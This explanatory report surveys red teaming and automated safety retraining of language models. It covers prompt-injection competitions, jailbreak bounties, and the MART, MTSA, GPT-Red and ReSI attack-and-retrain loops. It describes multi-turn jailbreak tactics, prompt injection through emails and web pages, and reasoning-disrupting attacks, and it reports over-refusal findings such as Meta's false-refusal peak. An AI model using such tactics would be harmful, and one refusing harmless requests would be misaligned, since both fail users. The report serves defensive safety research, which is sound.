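In the second competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so participants had probably not found every weakness when the competition ended. The success rates are higher than an attacker should expect in practice, because participants could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns.

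Dziemian and colleagues also tested some of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. Attacks that work on a strong model are therefore more useful to find, since they probably expose weaknesses many models share.

Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes of wording. Four of the five each came from a single participant. A large crowd may therefore help mainly by raising the chance of including someone who can find such attacks.

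The organisers gave each partner developer the attacks on its own models, but there is only indirect evidence of what developers changed as a result. Gray Swan later tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to training against an automated attacker, so the competitions may have contributed little to the improvement. If a developer did train on a competition's attacks, a later test drawn from the same competition would have the same weakness as Microsoft's 75% figure.

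Of the attacks collected in the second competition, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't included in that competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap somewhat exaggerates the progress, because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on the older model.

### What bounties pay for

Skilled attackers use a bounty's rules to decide where to spend their time. OpenAI's public programme, launched in March 2026, covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways round account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks in general, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm if it can take a specific step to fix them. OpenAI might therefore pay nothing for a serious weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

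Private programmes cover the most dangerous jailbreaks. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety tests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also covers universal jailbreaks that get past its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers.

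Other developers offered less in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, compared seven of them. Its *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that Google's programme accepted several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks, Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security problems, and DeepSeek had none.

Paying most for universal jailbreaks makes sense because someone planning a biological attack would need many answers and could use the same method to get each one. But the $50,000 reward doesn't cover bad chatbot advice about cold remedies, though far more people may ask about those. OpenAI's announcements of its two programmes contain no results, so they don't show how many findings led to repairs.

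### When outside testers find nothing

The four firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, which makes the result hard to interpret. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The limit is about 3% after 100 failed attempts and 0.03% after 10,000. Human testers change their approach as they learn, so their attempts aren't really independent, but a count of attempts would at least show how hard they had tried.

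OpenAI's largely automated internal search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. The internal testers could see the model's reasoning, which may have given them an advantage over the firms, although the firms may also have found attacks that didn't meet the criteria.

Other evidence suggests that determined specialists usually succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about a team that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies reported that every frontier model tested had been vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, though the attacks had become much harder to develop. A developer can therefore aim to make jailbreaks slow and difficult to find, but it shouldn't treat a report that found none as proof that none exist.

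Repairs also have to last, so OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing on each new model to check that later training hasn't undone the fixes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a team is on call around the clock to investigate new findings. Some repairs change the model through training, while others change the filters around it. A filter can be quicker to update, but it doesn't protect a version of the model that runs without it.

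### Do testers find what they are told to find?

Critics argue that red teaming reveals as much about the choice of testers and their instructions as about the model. The best evidence comes from Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024). *STAR* describes a method, developed at Google DeepMind, for giving red teamers more precise instructions. Software generated each assignment at random. For example, a tester might have to try to make the model break the rule against stereotypes, using moderate pressure, posing as someone looking for information, and targeting a particular demographic group. The tester then chose a topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

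The researchers sorted conversations from four sources into 20 themes. Besides their own, they used Anthropic's 2022 attacks, attacks from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly. Four of the themes show how different the sources were:

| Theme | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
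| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

STAR's testers concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. The other two groups had more open instructions but still focused on a few themes of their own. Testers who choose their own targets may still produce little variety, since people return to what they know and what works.

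All three groups largely missed advice and recommendations, the most common theme among users' complaints. The comparison overstates the failure, because users flag any behaviour they dislike, including a dull restaurant tip, and a red team shouldn't aim for the same mix of problems. But the paracetamol answer from the first section would also count as advice. A developer could search users' complaints for harmful cases and base red-team assignments on them.

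One reply to the critics is that directing testers is useful as long as the developer is open about it. Because STAR assigned targets at random, the researchers could compare failure rates between groups. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-White women than the separate results for race and gender would predict. Testers who chose their own targets might not have collected enough conversations about each group to show this. But precise assignments cover only the risks that someone thought to list, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that such assignments may hold specialists back. A sensible programme would use both precise and open-ended instructions.

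### What diverse teams add

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that members of stereotyped groups should help test for stereotypes, and cites a warning that teams without diversity can turn red teaming into "security theater". Weidinger and colleagues tested part of this idea. Annotators who belonged to the group under attack judged that the model had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the figure was 30% in the paper's text and 39% in its table. When the researchers analyzed the two rules separately, only the hate speech difference was statistically significant.

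The annotators disagreed most often about indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Members of the group were more likely to object to these. Annotators outside the group were more likely to treat a refusal or disclaimer as evidence that a conversation was acceptable.

Attackers who belonged to the group were not significantly more or less successful than those who didn't. This suggests that diversity matters more for recognising harm than for provoking it, so a developer with a limited budget should perhaps diversify the people who judge the conversations first. But success rates don't show whether the two sets of attackers found different faults, which would be a good reason to recruit both.

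Red teams may include experts from outside computer science less often than developers' own reports suggest. Meta included specialists in law and election fraud when it tested Llama 2, but none of the 22 people interviewed about their red-teaming work for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on it.

### Who decides what to repair

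According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, developers listen to established outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to make repairs, and don't promise to act. The article adds that researchers in private bounty programmes submit work without seeing the grading criteria, and can't discuss that work publicly without the developer's express consent.

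Developers have reasons for keeping this control. Publishing a working jailbreak before the repair is ready would help attackers, and repairing every reported fault could make a model refuse far too many requests. Someone has to set priorities, and the developer knows most about how people use the product. But the developer also loses out when a release is delayed, so it has an interest in rating a finding as minor.

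Two changes could limit that conflict of interest. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make it harder for a developer to play down a finding if outsiders can see the ratings. Dziemian and colleagues went further and gave the full record of attacks from their competition to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Both can rerun the attacks on later models to see which weaknesses the developers have not fixed.

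## Automated rounds of attack and retraining

Rerunning old attacks on a new model shows whether earlier fixes still work, but an update can also create weaknesses that nobody has attacked yet. Searching for these by hand is slow. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 350 people red-teaming Llama 2 took several months to gather 14 batches of prompts. A developer that releases a new version every few months can't repeat that for each one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an attacking model of the same name, describes existing red-teaming methods as a bottleneck because they don't scale.

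Researchers first automated the writing of attacks. More recently they have also begun to automate the choice of repair.

### One model attacks and another learns to resist

MART, developed mainly at Meta, is a good example of the basic algorithm. The team began with two copies of an older Meta language model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. One copy became the attacker and the other the target. People wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts, labelled by topic and style of attack, and the team kept about 1,700 of them for training. The attacker practised on pairs of prompts with the same topic and style, so that it could turn one harmful prompt into another like it. Each round then went as follows:

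1. The attacker reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models from the Llama 2 project score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew an unsafe answer become training data for the attacker. Answers that score well on both scales become training data for the target.
5. The team retrains both models and starts again.

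Ge and colleagues give three examples of the scores. In the first, a user says parents need to know what not to say in front of children, and the target lists swear words. The answer scores 0.02 for safety, so the prompt counts as a successful attack. In the second, the target flatly refuses to write an insulting tweet and scores 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness. The best thresholds were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, so this refusal would not go into the training data. In the third, a user asks how people might "skip" taxes, and the target answers that this is illegal and suggests legal ways to save. That answer scores 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it would go into the training data.

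Few answers passed both thresholds in the first round. The team got more answers to pass by putting a safety instruction in front of each prompt. In the last round, it sampled several answers per prompt instead.

| Answers the reward model scored as unsafe | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
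| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the team's own test prompts, violations fell by 84.7%. The attacker succeeded slightly more often in round 2, even though the target had improved. By round 4 it succeeded so rarely that the team could no longer collect enough training data and stopped. Retraining the attacker seemed worthwhile, because a rival method that adds a fixed string of near-gibberish to each prompt was the most effective attack in the first round but lost much of its effect once the target had trained against it.

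The 84.7% comes from the same safety reward model that had picked the target's training answers. Human raters found a smaller drop in violations on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of just over half. The target may have learned to satisfy the reward model without becoming equally safe. But the reward model also flagged only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not been trained with it. Much of the gap may therefore arise because the reward model overcounts violations in less safe models and undercounts them in safer ones.

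### Attacks that take several messages

MART's attacker had to succeed in one message, whereas a real user can hide a harmful aim by spreading it over a conversation. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to conversations of up to five turns. Its attacker could ask for the opposite of its goal, split a request into innocent-looking parts, play a role, or combine these tactics. It also wrote out its reasoning before each message, and its attacks became less effective when the team removed this reasoning from its training data.

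Retraining the target only on its last answer would miss mistakes made earlier, such as giving away the harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous recipe. Guo and colleagues instead picked a turn, had the target write two alternative replies, and continued the conversation from each to its end. Training then adjusts the target so that

(1/η) × (Δ_A − Δ_B) ≈ R_A − R_B

Here R_A is the score for safety and helpfulness at the end of the conversation that began with reply A, Δ_A is the change in that reply's log probability since the last version of the model, and η controls how much the model changes. If reply A leads to a final score of 0.9 and reply B to 0.3, training raises A's log probability relative to B's by about 0.6η. Training can therefore lower an early reply's probability relative to another's because of harm that appears three messages later.

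After three rounds, the final attacker succeeded against one small target, Zephyr-7B, 23.5% of the time, down from 74.5%. The success rate of RedQueen, a multi-turn attack method that wasn't used in training, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's table shows needless refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, while its text reports an increase of 5.62%. The attacker became less effective after about five turns, so these results are weak evidence about safety in conversations that last an hour.

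### Training against GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied the idea at a much larger scale. Its technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026) cites MART. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, the kind of attack that participants in Gray Swan's competitions wrote by hand.

Appen (2026), a company that sells training data and evaluation services, describes how GPT-Red's training works. Each scenario specifies what the attacker can change, such as part of an email or web page, and what counts as a failure. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes that failure. The models it attacks earn a reward for resisting the attack and still completing the user's task. If they only had to resist, they could earn the reward by ignoring every email they were supposed to read. GPT-Red trains against several different models at once, which probably makes it less likely to rely on one model's particular weaknesses.

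The Hacker News (2026) reports that the test scenarios included fraudulent payment instructions, stolen credentials and disabled two-factor authentication. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on a prompt-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. The two models surely differ in other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain all of the improvement. Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

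Appen argues that such systems still need testing in more languages, media and kinds of interaction. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but Microsoft also found new problems when it brought in testers who spoke other languages.

### Software that chooses the repair

After finding a weakness, a developer must decide what data to train on, which method to use and how long to train. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that makes these choices with minimal human intervention. The agent reduced faults such as sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks.

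*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes automated researchers, run on Anthropic's Claude model, that proposed training methods and data to fix ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude found a fix for all ten without degrading the trained models' capabilities. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap, while human researchers closed 20%. Claude didn't necessarily have better ideas, since software can try many more of them than people can.

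Trying many methods raises the risk of picking one that merely suits the test. The strongest evidence for the best methods is therefore that they also worked on benchmarks withheld from Claude and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so someone had recognised each problem and built a test for it before the automated work began.

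### One round of ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines automated attacks with an automated search for a repair. GPT-4o proposes and revises the training plans, while ordinary software runs them and enforces the limits.

ReSI begins each round by applying up to three attack methods to harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. It then keeps the attacks that succeed against the current model and removes duplicates.

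It then runs cheap pilots, typically with 512 successful attacks each, to see which source of attacks works best with which training method. One method trains the model on harmful requests alongside harmless look-alikes. Another teaches it to criticise its own answers. A third uses reinforcement learning and rewards safe answers to harmful requests and full, safe answers to harmless ones. ReSI ranks the pilots by

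safety gain = attack success rate before training − attack success rate after training

It normally measures this on 128 held-out WildJailbreak requests. For models that already resist most of these, it uses 50 prompts from a harder attack, H-CoT, which interferes with a model's reasoning about safety.

The best two combinations go on to full training, where ReSI can also adjust the mixture of data:

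λ_new + λ_replay + λ_general = 1

Some of the retraining data are examples built from the new attacks. Replay data, which come from earlier safety training, should preserve earlier fixes. General data, such as ordinary instructions with good answers, help preserve the model's other skills.

A retrained model passes the gate only if its safety gain is above zero and it loses no more than 3 percentage points on either compliance with harmless requests or instruction-following. ReSI measures both losses against the initial model. If it measured them against the latest model, a model could lose 3 points in every round, still pass, and be 12 points worse after four rounds.

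Here is a round with invented numbers. The initial model complied with 98% of harmless requests and followed 90% of instructions, so the limits are 95% and 87%. After one earlier round, attacks succeed on 32 of the 128 held-out requests, or 25%. In the pilots, recipe A reduces this to 12 and recipe B to 20, while recipe C raises it to 34 and drops out. Full training then gives these results:

| Version (invented numbers) | Successful attacks out of 128 | Safety gain | Harmless requests answered | Instructions followed | Passes |
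|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new safety data only | 4 | 21.9 points | 90% | 88% | No |
| A, with more harmless look-alikes | 6 | 20.3 points | 96% | 85% | No |
| A, with look-alikes, replay and general data | 8 | 18.8 points | 96% | 88% | Yes |
| B, new safety data only | 14 | 14.1 points | 98% | 89% | Yes |

The third version of A uses 3,000 new examples, 1,000 replayed examples and 1,000 general examples. ReSI adopts it because it has the larger safety gain of the two versions that passed. The limits stay at 95% and 87% in the next round, so the model can lose only one more point on either measure.

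A real round for Qwen3.6-27B went less smoothly. A pilot with about 1,000 examples cut the H-CoT attack's success rate to 16%. Full training on 4,092 examples cut it only to 26% and lowered instruction-following from the initial model's 98% to 92%, so the model failed the gate. ReSI then applied reinforcement learning to that model, which reduced the attack's success rate to 4% and raised instruction-following to 96%, enough to pass. The full run also changed the mixture and the amount of training, so the extra data may not have caused the worse results.

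The gate relies on small samples. By default, ReSI checks compliance on 50 harmless requests, so each request counts for 2 percentage points. If the limit is 95%, a model must answer at least 48 of the 50. A model that needlessly refuses 10% of harmless requests would still pass about one time in nine, and the chance that at least one such model passes grows with every version ReSI tries.

### What ReSI achieved

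The most important test used X-Teaming, an attack method that ReSI had not used for training or choosing between versions. X-Teaming plans several lines of attack for each of 159 harmful goals and adapts them over up to seven turns.

| Model | X-Teaming success before | X-Teaming success after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
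| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 27.7% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 37.7% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

The average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. These are single runs, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The drop on H-CoT, from 72–100% to 0–18%, is weaker evidence because ReSI had used some of the same prompts to choose between versions, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The table's results on harmless requests have the same weakness.

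Zheng and colleagues also ran X-Teaming against four leading models. It succeeded 56.7% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, 76.7% against GLM-5.3, 77.8% against Kimi K3 and 84.9% against Claude Opus 5. It succeeded less often against all four ReSI models, but this doesn't make them safer overall. The leading models answered 98.8% to 100% of the harmless requests, and only Qwen among the ReSI models reached that range. Zheng and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

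Comparing ReSI with other training methods is a better test of whether searching for a recipe helps. MAGIC trains an attacker and a target against each other by a fixed procedure. It cut X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen to the same 17.0%, though the resulting model answered only 92.0% of harmless requests. It barely helped DeepSeek, against which X-Teaming still succeeded 97.5% of the time. ReSI worked on both models, which supports its premise that different models need different repairs.

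All the safety figures depend on GPT-4o, which scored each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5, for completely fulfilling the harmful request, counted as a successful attack, so a response could contain "explicitly prohibited content", receive a 4 and count as a successful defence. The true share of harmful responses may therefore be higher than reported, for both the leading and the retrained models. GPT-4o was also used to choose which attacks to train on and which versions were safest, so a consistent mistake in its judgements would affect both the training and the test.

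ReSI's gate checked only instruction-following and refusals, so it missed some losses in other abilities. Ministral's accuracy on difficult science questions, for example, dropped from 71.2% to 66.2%. A developer who cares about medical answers would need to add a test of medical knowledge.

The process also soon stopped producing improvements. ReSI adopted one new version of Safin-1, two each of Qwen and Ministral, and three of DeepSeek, after which no further candidate passed the gate. At that point, X-Teaming attacks still succeeded 17% to 43% of the time. When a loop stops, its own attacks and repairs are no longer producing improvements, but the model may still be easy to attack in other ways.

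### How later training undoes repairs

*Safin-1.5* (2026) gives an example of further training undoing a safety repair. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where some of ReSI's developers also work, used a standard "unlearning" method to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Safin-1. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge fell from 82.6% to 56.9%, where guessing would give 25%. After a standard amount of further training, its accuracy rose to 81.7%, reversing almost all of the drop.

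Replay is the simplest protection against such losses, because the model keeps training on earlier data. In DeepSeek's third round, 20% of the examples were replayed safety data and another 20% were general data. In Ministral's second round, replay made up 44%. The recipes for Qwen list no replay, yet after its second round Qwen resisted every attack in HarmBench, a standard safety test left out of training. Zheng and colleagues didn't train the same model with and without replay, so their results can't show how much replay helped.

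Replaying old examples helps a model retain its responses to old attacks, but if a developer changes its policy, some of those examples will train the model to give the wrong response. Someone then has to find the outdated examples and remove or relabel them.

The Safin team tried to confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of a model. Safin-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that parts of its network are divided into many small units, or experts, and only a few process each word. The team added new experts and trained the model to keep its knowledge of biological and cyber weapons in them. The team deletes these experts before release but restores them whenever it trains the model further, so that new knowledge of these subjects is also stored there. After the same amount of further training, the released version scored 40.8% on the biology test. The drawback is that the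 developer must keep a complete version, which scored 82.8%, and protect it from theft.

The team then ran ReSI on this model to produce Safin-1.5. X-Teaming succeeded 32.1% of the time against Safin-1.5, compared with 64.8% against Safin-1, but successful HarmBench attacks rose from 1 in 400 to 5 in 400. Safin-1.5 answered 86.8% of harmless requests, the lowest share of any model the team compared.

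After ReSI, the model answered 86.8% of the prompts used to test over-refusal, down from 95.2% before and slightly below Safin-1's 88.4%. The model passed ReSI's automated gate despite this 8.4-point drop, even though the gate's default tolerance is 3 points. The team may have used a different tolerance, or the gate's sample may have been too small to reveal the large rise in over-refusal.

### What people still have to supply

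All of these systems started with human work. Meta's annotators wrote MART's first prompts, using the risk categories from Llama 2. MTSA's attacker learned from conversations built on hand-made templates, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't go beyond the coverage and quality of that material. ReSI starts from the requests in WildJailbreak. Its attack methods can disguise a request in thousands of ways, but they are unlikely to test for dangers missing from the original dataset.

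OpenAI suggests that people contribute varied issues and examples, and that software generate many more of them. When MART's attacker stopped producing useful attacks, Ge and colleagues similarly expected that further progress would need other attack methods or human red teamers.

People also decide what "unsafe" means, even when software applies the definition. MART's reward model, trained on labels from Meta's annotators, gave the list of swear words for parents almost the lowest possible safety score, which many parents would disagree with. An annotator might question a case like this, but an automated process counts it as a successful attack and generates more prompts like it. ReSI's judge uses a short summary of OpenAI's usage policies, which covers breaking the law, harming oneself or others, and using responses to harm others. A hospital or a school in another country might need different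 rules.

Some harms fit none of these definitions. ReSI sorts requests into harmful ones, which the model should refuse or redirect, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The paracetamol question was harmless, but the chatbot's answer left out a vital warning. ReSI's test of harmless requests checks for refusals but not for correctness, so this answer would count as a success. In reinforcement learning, it could earn a reward unless the safety judge flagged the missing warning.

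Advice was the most common theme among the user complaints that Weidinger and colleagues examined, and more automated jailbreaking would not improve the advice a model gives. A developer could take complaints about bad medical advice, have pharmacists write rules for scoring the answers, and use software to generate thousands of similar questions. In each round, a person would need to read a sample of the answers that passed, because the software can only count the mistakes its rules describe.

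## How developers judge whether a round made the model safer

After retraining a model to warn about paracetamol in cold remedies, a developer has to check whether the new version gives the warning and whether the training made anything else worse. Developers combine several kinds of test because each kind misses some problems.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Whether the new version handles the same prompts better than the old one | Problems for which nobody wrote a prompt |
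| Held-out attacks | Whether a repair works against attacks that did not inspire it | Attack methods that people invent later |
| Over-refusal set | Whether the model now declines harmless requests | Harmless requests that it answers wrongly |
| Expert grading | Whether answers meet professional standards | Rare failures, because experts can read only so many answers |
| Measurement on real traffic | How often something happens in use | The cause, because users and the product change too |
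| A/B test | How the new model changes what users do | Harm that leaves no trace in usage |
| Hands-on trial | Odd behaviour that nobody had thought to measure | How common that behaviour is |

For the paracetamol repair, a fixed set of 50 questions about combining medicines would show whether the warning now appears. An over-refusal set would show whether the model has started declining questions about doses, and a pharmacist would notice if the warning was wrong. An A/B test would probably show no difference, since few users ask such questions and a better answer may not change how much they chat.

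Hands-on comparisons need careful design. Before the launch of Meta's chat characters, annotators chatted with two versions and saw a response from each at every turn. Nie and colleagues continued the conversation with one response, picked at random. If they had always continued with the preferred response, the conversation would increasingly have reflected the better model's style.

The annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, which Nie and colleagues took as confirmation of steady progress. But it takes about 240,000 comparisons to distinguish 50.2% from an even split with 95% confidence, and about 1,500 to distinguish 52.5%.

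### How a test wears out

A test becomes less fair each time a developer uses it to make a decision, even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate versions that all respond safely 90% of the time. On a set of 100 prompts, their scores will typically vary by about 3 percentage points either way, and the best of the ten will score about 95%. The developer picks that version and reports a gain of 5 points over the old model, which scored 90%. The gain would probably disappear on 100 fresh prompts.

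Staff add to the problem if they read the failed answers and then write training data to fix those faults. The same weakness made Microsoft's 75% figure for Phi-3 hard to interpret. A developer therefore needs a working test set that staff can study freely and a reserve set that they use only for the final decision. The developer also has to replace the reserve set from time to time, because each decision reveals a little about it.

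Nie and colleagues kept their evaluation conversations completely separate from their training conversations and periodically refreshed the prompts. New prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so developers should also test the previous version of the model on them. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of easier prompts for an improvement in the model.

Fresh prompts don't help much if the grader is the same reward model that guided the training. Meta's reward models preferred each new pre-launch version in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, consistently more often than the human annotators did. After the launch, they preferred version 12 to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal conversations. In the A/B test, how regularly people used the characters barely changed, and how much active users used them fell by 2.9%. Nie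 and colleagues have since treated a reward-model preference rate above 65%, or a large gap between the rates on user and internal prompts, as a warning.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or about 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages, it would flag 99 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly in every million. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

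OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers because the cases are so rare.

A change in the detector can then look like a change in the model. Say the model responds badly to 20% of the real cases, and graders also record a bad response in 1% of the false alarms. The developer improves the detector so that it wrongly flags half as many messages:

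| In a million messages (invented numbers) | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Bad responses recorded | 30 | 25 |
| Bad responses as a share of flagged messages | 2.7% | 4.1% |

The model and its users are the same in both columns. A developer who counts bad responses per million messages would report a 17% improvement, while one who measures bad responses as a share of flagged messages would conclude that the model had become 50% worse.

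Chance adds further variation. Even a perfect detector would find only about 20 bad responses in a million messages. If it found 14 in the next million, the developer might announce a 30% fall, but a difference that large would occur roughly one time in three even if the model hadn't changed. A company with ChatGPT's traffic can solve this by counting more messages, though that won't correct a faulty detector.

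Staff can read the flagged messages, about 1,100 in this example, and discard the false alarms. Finding what the detector missed is much harder, because the one missed case is among 998,901 unflagged messages, which are too many to read.

Revising a taxonomy causes a similar problem. Imagine that a developer's definition covers only severe symptoms. A million messages contain 100 such cases, and the model responds badly to 20 of them. The developer then widens the definition to include isolated delusions, which adds 300 milder cases, and the model responds badly to only 15 of those. The failure rate drops from 20% to about 9%, even though the model has not changed and still responds badly to 20 of the 100 severe cases.

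OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies and methods, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Developers should replace a poor definition even if doing so breaks a trend line. They can score the old model's responses under the new definition, or report results under both definitions for a round or two, so that readers can separate the effect of the new definition from the effect of the training.

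### What a week of engagement can show

Nie and colleagues ran a seven-day A/B test for every new version of Meta's characters and for promising changes to the training recipe, usually with 10% of users in each group. Because they assigned users at random, a school holiday or a news event should affect both groups equally. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance therefore comes from the model.

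They measured engagement breadth (how regularly users came back) and depth (how much active users did), and reported each as

lift = 100 × (average in test group / average in control group − 1)

If users were active in 20% of periods in the control group and 21% in the test group, the lift is 5%. A confidence interval gives the range of true lifts that fit the data reasonably well. Both averages are estimates, so the team used Fieller's method, which accounts for the uncertainty in each and can produce a range that extends further on one side than the other. If the range includes zero, the new version may have had no effect, as in some of Meta's small tests before launch. Later tests had clearer results, such as version 14's increases of 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth.

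The depth figure can be misleading on its own because it excludes users who stayed away. Suppose the control group has 50 heavy users who send 10 messages each and 50 light users who send 2 each, for an average of 6. If the new version drives away half of the light users, the average among the rest is 7.3, a 22% increase, even though nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall in that case, so it helps to report both.

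Neither figure measures harm. Usage data look the same whether someone who chats more is enjoying a better product or neglecting his friends. Emotional reliance can also take months to develop, so a seven-day test could miss it. A model may also harm people who don't use it. If a new version gives better help to fraudsters, they may use it more, while their victims appear in neither group.

Serious harm is also too rare for such a test. If the current version contributed to a crisis for 10 in every million users each week and the new version doubled this to 20, a test with a million users in each group could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference, even if the company learned of every case.

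A developer could run the comparison for longer and count safety failures as well as messages, but leaving some users on a version it believes is less safe raises an ethical problem. A/B tests are therefore most useful for detecting unexpected changes in a model that has already passed its safety tests.

### When one round's repair becomes the next round's fault

Meta's false refusal rate shows why developers have to repeat the whole set of tests in every round. In conversations from internal testing, the rate rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then settled near 20% by version 15. Nie and colleagues report an overall improvement of 25.5%, which implies version 1 started at about 27%.

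They attribute the peak to over-cautious safety tuning, which later rounds corrected. Two other measurements fit this explanation. The share of cooperative answers dipped in the same versions, and characters departed from their descriptions more often in version 5 (22.2% of the time, up from 17.9%). Such departures include refusing to discuss appropriate topics. A developer who tracked only harmful answers might have counted versions 5 and 6 as successes.

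Nie and colleagues' process corrected the false refusals only because they were measuring them, though they describe it as self-correcting. They asked annotators about false refusals throughout the project and had a language model count them in each version. The correction could also have made the characters too permissive, so the next round needs both new attacks and new harmless prompts.

Meta updated its prompts and revised its metrics over time, which may also explain some of the change in results. Small differences between distant versions therefore mean little, but the peak above 30% is large enough to take seriously.

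### How far to trust an automated judge

Most of these tests produce too many answers for people to read, so developers have a language model grade them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the share of answers such a judge approves is usually a biased estimate of the true share. Applied to safety, their formula is

share judged safe = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

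Here θ is the true share of safe answers, q₁ is the chance that the judge approves a safe answer, and q₀ is the chance that it rejects an unsafe one. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and retraining raises θ from 85% to 95%, the share of answers judged safe rises only from 81% to 87%. Both versions look less safe than they are, and the measured improvement is 6 percentage points instead of 10.

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can reverse the calculation:

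θ = (share judged safe + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With a judged share of 87%, this gives 0.57 / 0.6, or 95%. To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. In one example with the same judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labelled answers to reduce the uncertainty in the result to less than 10 percentage points.

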